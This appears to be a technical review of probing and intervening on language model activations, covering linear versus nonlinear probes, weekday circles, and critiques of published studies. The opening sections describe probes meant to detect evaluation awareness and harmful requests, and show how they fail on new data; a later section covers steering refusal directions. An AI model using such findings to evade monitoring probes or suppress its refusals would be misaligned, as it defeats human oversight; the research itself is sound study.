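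*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) measured such a failure. Other researchers had trained probes to detect whether a language model is facing a test or an ordinary user, using benchmark questions for one class and chat messages for the other. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts of matched length, and applied it to two other groups: chat messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test at layer 24.

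| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0% | 0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |

The two-group probe detected the benchmark format. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. Results were nearly the same at the other reported layers.

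The labels in the last two rows are debatable, however, because a model receives only the text. A multiple-choice question looks like a test whatever its source, while the opening line of a dialogue does not. The four-group probe may also have succeeded by learning to recognise the groups, since its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts and one model had written all the rewrites. Testing the probe on prompts from a fifth, unseen source would be better.

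*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests. Earlier studies of such requests had also published plots that clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, but recognised only 0% to 43% of harmful requests in new datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one probe scored 99.4% on familiar datasets and 7.5% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

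Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to wording. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, scored over 95% on most of the same dataset pairs. They also replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe still classified 79% of the altered requests from one dataset as harmful. When they changed the phrasing too, it classified only 4% as harmful.

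The figures for new datasets exaggerate the failure in one respect. Each new dataset contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, and the probes called nearly everything in them harmless. The direction could be wrong, or it could still rank harmful prompts higher, with only the cut-off in the wrong place. AUROC on a mixture of new harmful and harmless prompts would distinguish the two.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports this measurement for a related task, detecting malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy.

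An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, so much of the signal transfers when the training data are varied. But varied data don't remove the shortcut. Eleven of the datasets contained only one class, so knowing which dataset an example came from was enough to predict its label, but the gap was also present in datasets with both classes. Standard corrections such as reweighting the examples did not close it.

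Holding out whole datasets is the minimum control when classes and sources overlap. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a useful baseline, the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the two sets. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence for the concept.

### Linear against nonlinear probes

When a linear probe fails, the concept may be absent from the activations or present in a nonlinear form. A common way to tell is to train a small neural network on the same activations. If the network succeeds, the activations contain the information.

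A high score from a nonlinear probe is weaker evidence about the model than one from a linear probe, because the nonlinear probe may compute the concept itself. For example, a linear probe can't read Leung's negated sentiment, the XOR of polarity and negation, at layer 0, but a small network that receives both could compute it. That network might score 100% before the language model had combined the two. A sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input.

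The best-known case of apparent nonlinearity is the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer network on lists of moves until it could predict legal next moves. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7%.

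Li and colleagues also tested the objection that a flexible probe might work out the board by itself. On an untrained copy of the network, the nonlinear probe's error was about 26%, hardly better than the linear probe's 27–29%. The nonlinear probe was therefore not working out the board by itself, and it was reasonable to conclude that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

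| Probe | Range of accuracy over layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the comparison and obtained 90.8–99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

The reason is another XOR. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered moves, so a disc's colour is the XOR of "mine or yours" and "odd or even". The network had a direction for "mine or yours", but the colour it indicates flips at every move, so a linear probe for colour trained on all moves together finds almost nothing. Even the 75% accuracy has little to do with colour. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time, and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score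 about 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76%.

A nonlinear probe can compute this XOR from whether the disc belongs to the current player and whether the move number is odd or even. Its success was evidence that the network tracked the board, but the probe had to be nonlinear because of the labels the researchers chose.

This suggests checking any gap between linear and nonlinear probes by splitting the data by a variable that might reverse the label, such as the player to move, negation or the language of the text, and training a linear probe on each part. If the separate probes succeed and their directions are roughly opposite, the label is probably an XOR of a linear feature and that variable. Not every nonlinear label can be made linear by this kind of relabelling. For example, if a concept is present near the middle of an axis and absent at both ends, the separate probes will also fail unless the variable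 distinguishes the two ends.

### Which of the four claims a probe supports

A high held-out score that survives the controls supports linear separability only for the label, dataset, layer and token position tested. It supports a shared direction only if the probe also transfers between contexts, such as from formal to casual texts. AUROC is better than accuracy for testing transfer because a misplaced cut-off doesn't lower it.

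A two-class probe doesn't test for a graded line. A linear regression on graded labels comes closer if the test set includes intermediate cases.

A low score is weak evidence against any of these claims. As *Excess Separability* points out, it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen location. In the Othello network, using a different label at the same location reversed the result.

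Only an intervention, not a probe score, can support the claim that a network uses a direction. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

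## Testing whether a direction is used, and whether a structure is curved

The later layers of a network may not use the score w·h that a linear probe computes from an activation h. Suppose the output depends on h only through u·h, where u is another direction. If w and u are perpendicular, moving h along w does not change the output, even if the probe classifies every text correctly.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found unused information of this kind in a vision network trained to count black shapes. The network keeps one activation vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector that combines information from all the patches. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the vector of a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that vector with one from an image with a different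 count, the network's answer stayed the same.

Huang and Chang found that the probe was much less accurate in the middle layers, yet the same replacement there could change the answer from 1 to 2. For the summary vector, the probe was over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but replacing the vector changed the answer only in the final layers. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the earlier summary, because the patches still held the original count, and Huang and Chang suggest that the network was still copying information from them into the summary.

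### Adding, removing and swapping a component

Three kinds of intervention can test whether a model uses a unit concept direction w. Suppose sentiment scores w·h average 10 over a set of film reviews, a positive review scores 12, and its matched negative version scores 8.

| Intervention | New activation | New score of the positive review | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h + αw | 8 if α = −4 | Whether the direction can change the output |
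| Remove | h − (w·h − m)w, where m is the average score | 10 | Whether the output depends on differences along it |
| Swap | h + (w·h′ − w·h)w, where h′ comes from the negative version | 8 | Whether a difference of ordinary size matters |

Some researchers remove a component by setting it to zero instead of the average. Here a score of 0 would be far outside the usual range, so the output might change only because the activation was abnormal. Adding a large multiple of w has the same problem.

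Removing a direction is an established way to check a probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured the change in the model's performance. In the same kind of test, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction while a model classified phrases from film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. On a balanced two-class task, that would take a perfect model from 100% to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, so the model stores part of a phrase's sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own. A test at a single token can therefore miss much of a direction's effect.

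Tigges and colleagues also added increasingly negative multiples of the direction while GPT-2 small continued an enthusiastic review. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, but the smooth change and the results of their swaps gave them some confidence.

### Random directions and side effects

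Any large enough disturbance can change a model's output, so an intervention needs a comparison with random directions. In the tests described earlier, swapping the sentiment component between matched texts often reversed Pythia-1.4b's preference. Swapping the component along a random direction reversed it in none of the template prompts and 0.6% of the real phrases.

This control is weak because it hardly moves the activation. In the 2,048 dimensions of Pythia-1.4b's activations, a random direction typically captures only about 1/45 of the length of the difference between two activations. A fairer control moves the activation as far as the real intervention. In the example above, the sentiment swap moves it by 4, so the control should move it by 4 in a random direction. That changes the sentiment score by only about 4/45 ≈ 0.09, so nearly all of the control's effect comes from the disturbance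 itself rather than the change in sentiment. The direction of an unrelated concept is also worth testing, since real activations may hardly vary along a random direction.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) made a finer comparison for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. The study removed different sets of features, including random sets, and checked that the model stayed coherent. Removing features chosen partly by their activity flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's direction. So even when a model uses part of a probe's direction, the probe's weights may not show which part.

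Researchers also need to measure side effects. If removing a sentiment direction lowers accuracy on sentiment from 95% to 60%, and on an unrelated grammar task from 90% to 60%, the removal has probably damaged the model in general. For steering, researchers can check the model's loss on unrelated text and whether properties that should stay fixed, such as length or formality, have changed. If they chose the direction because it had a large effect, they also need to run the final test on new prompts.

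### Three ways a concept can fail to be one direction

Points that form an arc in a linear projection also curve in activation space, but a curve in a UMAP or t-SNE plot does not show that they do. Even when the points do curve, the word "nonlinear" can mean several things.

| Arrangement | Example | What a linear readout recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Several directions | Latitude along one direction and longitude along another | Both quantities |
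| A curved set of points in a flat subspace | Days of the week on a circle in a plane | Both coordinates of the circle, and whether it is a given day, but not the order of the days along one line |
| No linear readout | A concept present on an inner ring and absent on an outer one | Almost nothing |

For example, if the two rings have radii of 1 and 3 and equally many points, the best line classifies 70% of the points correctly, but scores along any direction in the plane have an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear probe could recover the concept from the distance to the centre. A linear probe could too if another coordinate of the activation encoded that distance, so a plot of one plane can't rule out a linear readout.

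Lee and colleagues list published examples of several shapes, including spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and onion-like layers for token position in an older type of network. Researchers disagree about whether to call a circle linear. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept both answers, calling a circle linear because it lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

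### The days-of-the-week circle

Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, they grouped dictionary vectors that had high cosine similarity into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's vectors alone and applied PCA. One cluster responded to days of the week, and the days lay on a circle in calendar order on its second and third principal components. The first component reflected intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Other clusters gave circles for months and for years of the 20th century.

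The projection from the rebuilt vectors to the plot is linear, and neither the autoencoder nor PCA receives the calendar order. But the researchers picked the clusters and components by looking at them. Seven days placed at random on a circle fall into calendar order one time in 360, so someone who looks through many planes could find this order by chance. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

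A plane fitted to the labels would be much weaker evidence, because if seven tight clusters have affinely independent centres, a linear map can place them around a circle in any order, including alphabetical order.

Two unrelated features could also share a plane, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the plane could be split. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates are statistically independent, or if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, one of them with fewer dimensions. They turned this into two scores:

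- **Separability index.** This is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share under any rotation. It is zero for independent coordinates. For seven equally common days at exact points on a circle, it is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to name a day, because one coordinate already narrows the day down to at most two.
- **Mixture index.** This is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around some line. It is high if one feature is usually absent, because the points then lie along the other. A circle scores low, since a line can pass through at most two of the seven days.

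The weekday, month and year clusters all ranked in the top 28 of the 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Both scores are purely statistical, so they don't show whether a model uses the plane. GPT-2 apparently can't use its own plane for calendar arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" right, and guessing would get about 7.

Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on these models. They took the activation at the weekday's token, reduced it to its top five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the day from this plane and the prompt asks for two days after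 Monday, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

In the early layers, intervening on the plane worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. This shows that the plane carries nearly all the information about the day that the model needs for this task. The intervention also usually worked better than replacing only the top five principal components. That comparison is less important, and it is uneven because replacing the components left the rest of the activation in place, including any other trace of the original day.

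Two further tests make it less likely that the fitted map created the effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane the autoencoder found. The new answer then scored on average 2.01 higher than the original answer, compared with 2.58 higher for the plane fitted to the prompts. They also moved activations to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and concluded from the model's answers that it uses the angle to determine the day.

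### What linear probes find on a circle

Each coordinate of the circle is a linear function of the activation, so a linear regression can recover both coordinates. A linear probe can also pick out any single day. If Monday is at (1, 0), its neighbours are at x = 0.62, so the line x = 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days. Seven such probes, one for each day, would be 100% accurate without revealing that the days form a circle.

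There is still no single direction for "later in the week". The shifts from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, and the seven shifts from each day to the next add up to zero. If the days are numbered from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), the best linear regression on the two coordinates explains 66% of the variance in the numbers. But it predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because they are neighbours on the circle.

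Real activations often contain more than one circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive coordinates that also include higher-frequency waves, such as cos(4πa/7) and sin(4πa/7), usually with smaller amplitudes. Adding this pair raises the explained variance in the day numbers from 66% to 87%, and a third pair raises it to 100%. Karkada and colleagues show that linear decoding of a position improves in this way as a probe receives more components, and they confirm it for historical years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. A linear regression can therefore be accurate even when the points are strongly curved, so the claim of a graded line needs a stricter check of spacing and straightness.

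### Measuring curved representations

Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of activations a representation manifold. In the 2026 studies of these manifolds, a picture is usually only the starting point.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare shapes by how well they predict distances. Each hypothesis gives an ideal distance between any two labels. If dates lie on a circle of radius 1, two dates half a year apart should be 2 apart, and two dates three months apart about 1.41. The method finds the linear projection whose distances best match the ideal ones, then measures the mismatch on held-out points:

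S = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

Researchers tried seven shapes, including lines, circles and separate clusters, on prompts about three people who did something at different times. When the question was who acted first, a circle usually fitted the dates best. When the question was who was born in a certain season, separate clusters fitted best in most of the models. On a task about durations, real labels fitted better than random ones in three models, with −log S (higher is better) between 2.2 and 2.6 for the real labels and about 0.5 for the random ones.

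Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by their method lowered the model's accuracy, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the curve, since noise would also destroy information stored along a straight line.

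Their other evidence of use is a correlation of 0.51 between the quality of the fit and accuracy on the task, which appeared only in the three Llama models that performed above chance. A good fit is not enough for high accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B fitted the circle of dates better than any other model they tested, but it chose the right person only 36% of the time, and guessing among three names gives 33%.

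Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a curve of activations with probes and steering. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation. The activations for nine means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a curve in a PCA plot.

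A nine-way linear probe identified the mean with 0.87 accuracy in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, so the means were linearly separable. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and did worse on pairs farther away. If a single direction represented "larger mean", the probe would have worked across the whole range.

To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean as intended but had the side effect of making the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving the activation along the curve instead kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight path leaves the curve and passes through a region with no ordinary activations for that standard deviation. Similarly, on a weekday circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday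 and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

Sarfati and colleagues note that their study covers only numerical settings. Its results therefore don't show that sentiment or truthfulness is also curved. A second method of following the curve, based on the probes' directions, kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Structure in the activations and structure the model uses

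A network's activations can contain structure that comes from the data but that the network never uses. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes each number independently. A plot of its activations will show the curve, although no step of the computation depends on it.

Karkada and colleagues give good reasons to take this possibility seriously for circles. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mostly on the time between them. If it depends only on that time, the principal components of word vectors learned from these frequencies are sines and cosines of the time of year, and the top two put the months on a circle. Learning such vectors involves no calendar arithmetic. The circle remained even when they deleted the months' co-occurrences with one another from the data, because seasonal words such as "ski"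 and "beach" still link each month to a time of year.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, whose word vectors reproduce the circle of fifths. We should therefore expect a circle from the statistics of language, whether or not a model uses it to compute anything. A model can still learn a circle from word statistics and then use it, and Karkada and colleagues don't conclude that models ignore such shapes.

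*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its circular representations of weekdays and months to do arithmetic. The model could find the month six months after August by rotating half a turn around the circle of months. The paper found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They first located the addition by swapping small subspaces between prompts. Just before the last part of layer 18, replacing the starting month at the prompt's final token produced the predicted new answer over 95% of the time. Just after that part, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model combines the month and the number there. Yet at that token, probes found no reliable circle for the resulting month until layers 22–25.

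Next, they copied the result of "6+8=" into prompts about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across such prompts, it gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. The copied results preserved the difference between a sum of 3 and one of 15, which share a position on a twelve-month circle, so the model stored more than that position.

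The activations at layer 18 contain circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers by moving activations around these circles, but they had to use ten times the natural radius, which put the activations far outside their usual range.

This doesn't overturn the intervention result from Engels and colleagues, who used other models and changed the activation at the weekday's own token, mostly in early layers. Their result shows that later layers get the day from the plane, but it leaves open whether those layers calculate by moving around the circle or only look up which day it is.

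*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, makes the strongest case that curved structure affects behaviour. The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the most probable answer in turn. On a straight path, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from the model's ordinary outputs was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path.

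They then reversed the test by starting from a smooth sequence of ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. They didn't direct the search toward the curve, but they did confine it to 32 principal components of the space in which they had fitted the curve.

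The steering comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, because the curve follows the average activation for every day between the two ends, while the straight path uses only the ends. A fairer comparison would use short straight steps from each day's average to the next, which would show whether the smooth bend matters or only passing through the averages in order. Steering along the weekday curve at layer 28 is compatible with decimal addition at layer 18, because by layer 28 the model has already converted its sum back into a day.

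## Published cases in which the plot and the linear test disagreed

The researchers who found circles of weekdays followed up their plots with interventions, but others have relied more on the plots. In three of the cases below, about refusal, instructions and image concepts, other measurements support a different conclusion than the plot does. In the last, about types of reasoning, a plot and a linear probe agree, but the conclusion is still doubtful.

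### Refusal in six small models

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that shifting a model's activations along a single direction changes how often it refuses. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) disputed that refusal is so simple in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, and concluded that it is "inherently nonlinear and multidimensional".

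They ran harmful and harmless prompts through six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from a dataset for attacking models' safety training. At every layer, they recorded the last token's activation after attention and again after the MLP. They reduced the dimensionality of these activations with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, then scored how well the two kinds of prompt separated.

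The score is the generalized discrimination value (GDV). To compute it for points with D coordinates, standardise each coordinate (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation) and halve the result. Then average the distances between points of the same class and the distances between points of different classes, and take

GDV = (average within-class distance − average between-class distance) / √D.

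Classes that overlap completely score 0, and two very compact, separate clusters can score close to −1. The table gives the best score for each method and the layer where it occurred.

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | −0.45 (layer 12) | −0.62 (layer 9) | −0.69 (layer 16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | −0.51 (layer 24) | −0.60 (layer 11) | −0.80 (layer 15) |
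| Qwen2-0.5B (24 layers) | −0.46 (layer 1) | −0.73 (layer 5) | −0.87 (layer 5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B (28 layers) | −0.44 (layer 4) | −0.71 (layer 2) | −0.89 (layer 18) |
| Bloom-560M (24 layers) | −0.41 (layer 5) | −0.60 (layer 23) | −0.65 (layer 22) |
| Bloom-3B (30 layers) | −0.40 (layer 6) | −0.63 (layer 28) | −0.66 (layer 25) |

t-SNE and UMAP scored better than PCA in every model. Hildebrandt and colleagues inferred that refusal has a nonlinear structure that a linear method can't capture.

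### Why the scores differ

The scores measure plotted positions rather than activations. t-SNE and UMAP pull neighbours into compact groups and can make weak clusters look strong, so they should score better than PCA even when the classes differ along a single direction.

Rotating a plot also changes its score. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the GDV with an example of two round clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.2. These score −0.72, and the best straight line between them classifies 99.98% of points correctly. Turning the plot by 45°, so that the clusters lie side by side, leaves their separation unchanged but changes the score to about −0.40, which is also the weakest PCA score in the table.

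The standardising step causes this. When the clusters lie side by side, only the horizontal coordinate distinguishes them. The vertical coordinate contains only the spread within each cluster, and standardising stretches it until it varies as much as the horizontal one. PCA always places two compact clusters of equal size side by side, because its first axis runs through both centres. A t-SNE or UMAP plot can have any orientation.

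The effect is larger with tighter clusters. If the centres are 20 standard deviations apart, the score is −0.44 when the clusters lie side by side and −0.90 when they lie on a diagonal. Qwen2-1.5B scored −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP, the largest gap in the table. Orientation alone could produce a gap of that size, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much it contributed.

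Schilling and colleagues designed the GDV to measure class separation without projecting the data first, partly because t-SNE plots depend heavily on their settings. Two of them later co-wrote the refusal study, which applied the GDV to projections.

The table also compares different places in each network. Every entry is the best of 32 to 60 scores, two per layer, and in no model did two methods reach their best score at the same point. (The two layer-5 entries for Qwen2-0.5B come from different components of that layer.)

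The labels also show which dataset each prompt came from, not whether the model refused it, so differences in wording and format alone could explain the separation. Wording probably matters here, because Qwen2-0.5B had its best PCA score right after the first layer's attention component, where the model has done very little processing.

Hildebrandt and colleagues did not compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one, and their conclusion needs that comparison. They computed the difference in means at each layer but did not report how well it classifies prompts, and they trained no linear classifier. Training both kinds of probe on the same activations and scoring them on held-out prompts would show whether the nonlinear probe classifies better.

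A single linear direction could produce the pattern in the table. In the earlier example of two classes 16 apart in 4,096 dimensions, one direction classifies more than 99.999% of points correctly. A PCA plot of those classes would score about −0.44, while a neighbour plot would show two separate clusters and could score much better.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also point to smaller clusters among the harmful prompts at some layers. These may be real, since harmful requests come in several kinds. But a hyperplane can separate two classes even if one consists of several clusters, so sub-clusters are not evidence of nonlinearity.

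### Several directions for refusal

Two later studies, which worked in the full activation space, give better reasons to doubt that refusal is one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that affect refusal. They found several independent ones, as well as cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding a few basic directions with non-negative weights.

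Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other under intervention. Later layers process the whole activation, so a change along one direction can alter how the model responds to the other. The researchers therefore judge independence by the effects of interventions rather than by angles.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Some concern safety, and others involve requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or only look harmful. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 32 benign prompts from the average for 32 prompts that call for refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4–0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one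 group, and refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests formed another.

Cosines around 0.5 are good evidence that the directions differ but weak evidence that the refusal categories share a common core, because most of the directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose that the averages for two refusal categories and the benign average are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the benign average to the two refusal averages meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of this size can therefore arise even if two refusal categories are no more alike than either is like a benign request.

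The interventions are better evidence that the directions share something. Steering the model along any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and benign prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. These similar effects are less surprising given the geometry, because if 11 directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with their average.

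These findings don't show that refusal is nonlinear. One hyperplane can separate all the refusals from the answers even when the shifts from answered requests to different kinds of refusal are perpendicular, as in the earlier example of formal and casual texts. Each kind of refusal then has its own linear score.

A model could still combine linear scores in a nonlinear way, for instance by refusing whenever any one of them is high. Only interventions can test this, because it concerns how the model uses the directions. Taken together, the three studies best support the view that refusal involves several linear directions. Refusal may also be nonlinear in some sense, but the GDV scores don't support that claim.

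### Instructions that overlapped in a linear plot

In the refusal study, the nonlinear plots looked better than the linear ones, and the researchers took this as a sign of nonlinearity. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a linear separation that wasn't visible in their linear plot.

They claim that OLMo-2 models form a compact representation of an instruction before reading the question that follows it. To see how these representations are arranged, they took eight instructions and had a chatbot rephrase each one 200 times. One instruction asked for the comparative form of an adjective, and another asked for an adjective's antonym. Others asked for an animal's typical colour, whether an animal can fly, or which of two statements is sarcastic. The researchers recorded one activation per rephrasing, at the instruction's last token.

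In their two-dimensional LDA plot, only some tasks overlapped, such as the comparative and antonym ones. The earlier t-SNE plot, which showed separate task clusters, comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023).

Overlap in the LDA plot is weak evidence of overlap in the full space, because eight tasks can have seven LDA axes and the plot shows only two. If the centres of the eight tasks are all equally far apart, the seven axes separate the tasks equally well and the choice of two is arbitrary. A plot of any two axes then keeps, on average, 2/7 (29%) of the squared distance between centres.

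Some pairs of classes lose much more of their separation than the average pair. If the eight centres form an even ring in the plot, neighbouring centres are only 27% as far apart as in the full space. Two neighbouring classes with centres 8 standard deviations apart are almost perfectly separable in the full space. In the plot, their centres would be about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and the best line between them would classify only 86% of their points correctly.

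The linear probe's accuracy of over 98% confirms that the projection caused the overlap, but a baseline trained on word counts would make the result more informative. Most rephrasings of the antonym instruction probably contain "antonym" or "opposite", and a probe could recognise the task from traces of those words. The result therefore supports linear separability but not the stronger claim that the model represents the task independently of its wording.

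The contrast with the earlier t-SNE plot is also not a fair comparison of methods, because Hendel and colleagues used a different model, LLaMA 7B, and conveyed each task through examples rather than an instruction. They plotted 50 vectors per task, each from a different set of examples. They also measured distances in the full space and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the plot is not the only evidence for their clusters. Nobody has shown that t-SNE would have separated the two adjective tasks in OLMo-2.

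The evidence that these representations combine nonlinearly is weaker than it looks. It comes from the test in which Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from one or two layers into a run without the instruction. On the flying task, for example, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well, but copying either one alone worked much less well.

Part of this could come from measuring the effect by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is the model's top choice, ½ if it is second, and so on. Suppose that copying either layer alone moves the answer from 100th place to 20th, a gain of 0.04, and copying both moves it to second place, a gain of 0.49. The joint gain is about six times the sum of the separate ones, but the answer's logit might have risen by the same amount each time. The study also reports logits and describes the same pattern for them in the larger models.

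The significance tests are unreliable. For each pair of layers, the test scores 100 prompts, with a 1 if the joint effect was at least the sum of the separate effects and a 0 otherwise. The average score should be compared with 0.5, but the published t-values match a comparison with 50. For layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, the 1B model after supervised fine-tuning has a t-value of −1,012, which is what 62 ones and 38 zeros give when compared with 50, since (0.62 − 50)/0.0488 ≈ −1,012. Any set of ones and zeros has an average far below 50, so the extremely small p-values carry no information.

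Working backwards from the t-values gives a more modest result. For that pair of layers, the joint effect equaled or exceeded the sum of the separate effects in 62% of prompts, and in only about half after a further stage of training. For some other pairs, the figure was over 90%. Nonlinear interaction between layers is still plausible because the layers in between are nonlinear, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for linear separability.

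### Image and text concepts

Some models convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so a photograph of a banana ends up near a caption that mentions one. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied four such models, including OpenAI's CLIP, in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 image and caption vectors to get dictionaries of directions, which they call concepts.

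In the UMAP plot of the concepts, each point is a learned direction rather than an activation. Its colour gives its modality score, which is the concept's average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A concept active only on images scores 1, and one active only on text scores 0. Most concepts scored close to 0 or 1, and the two groups occupied different clusters.

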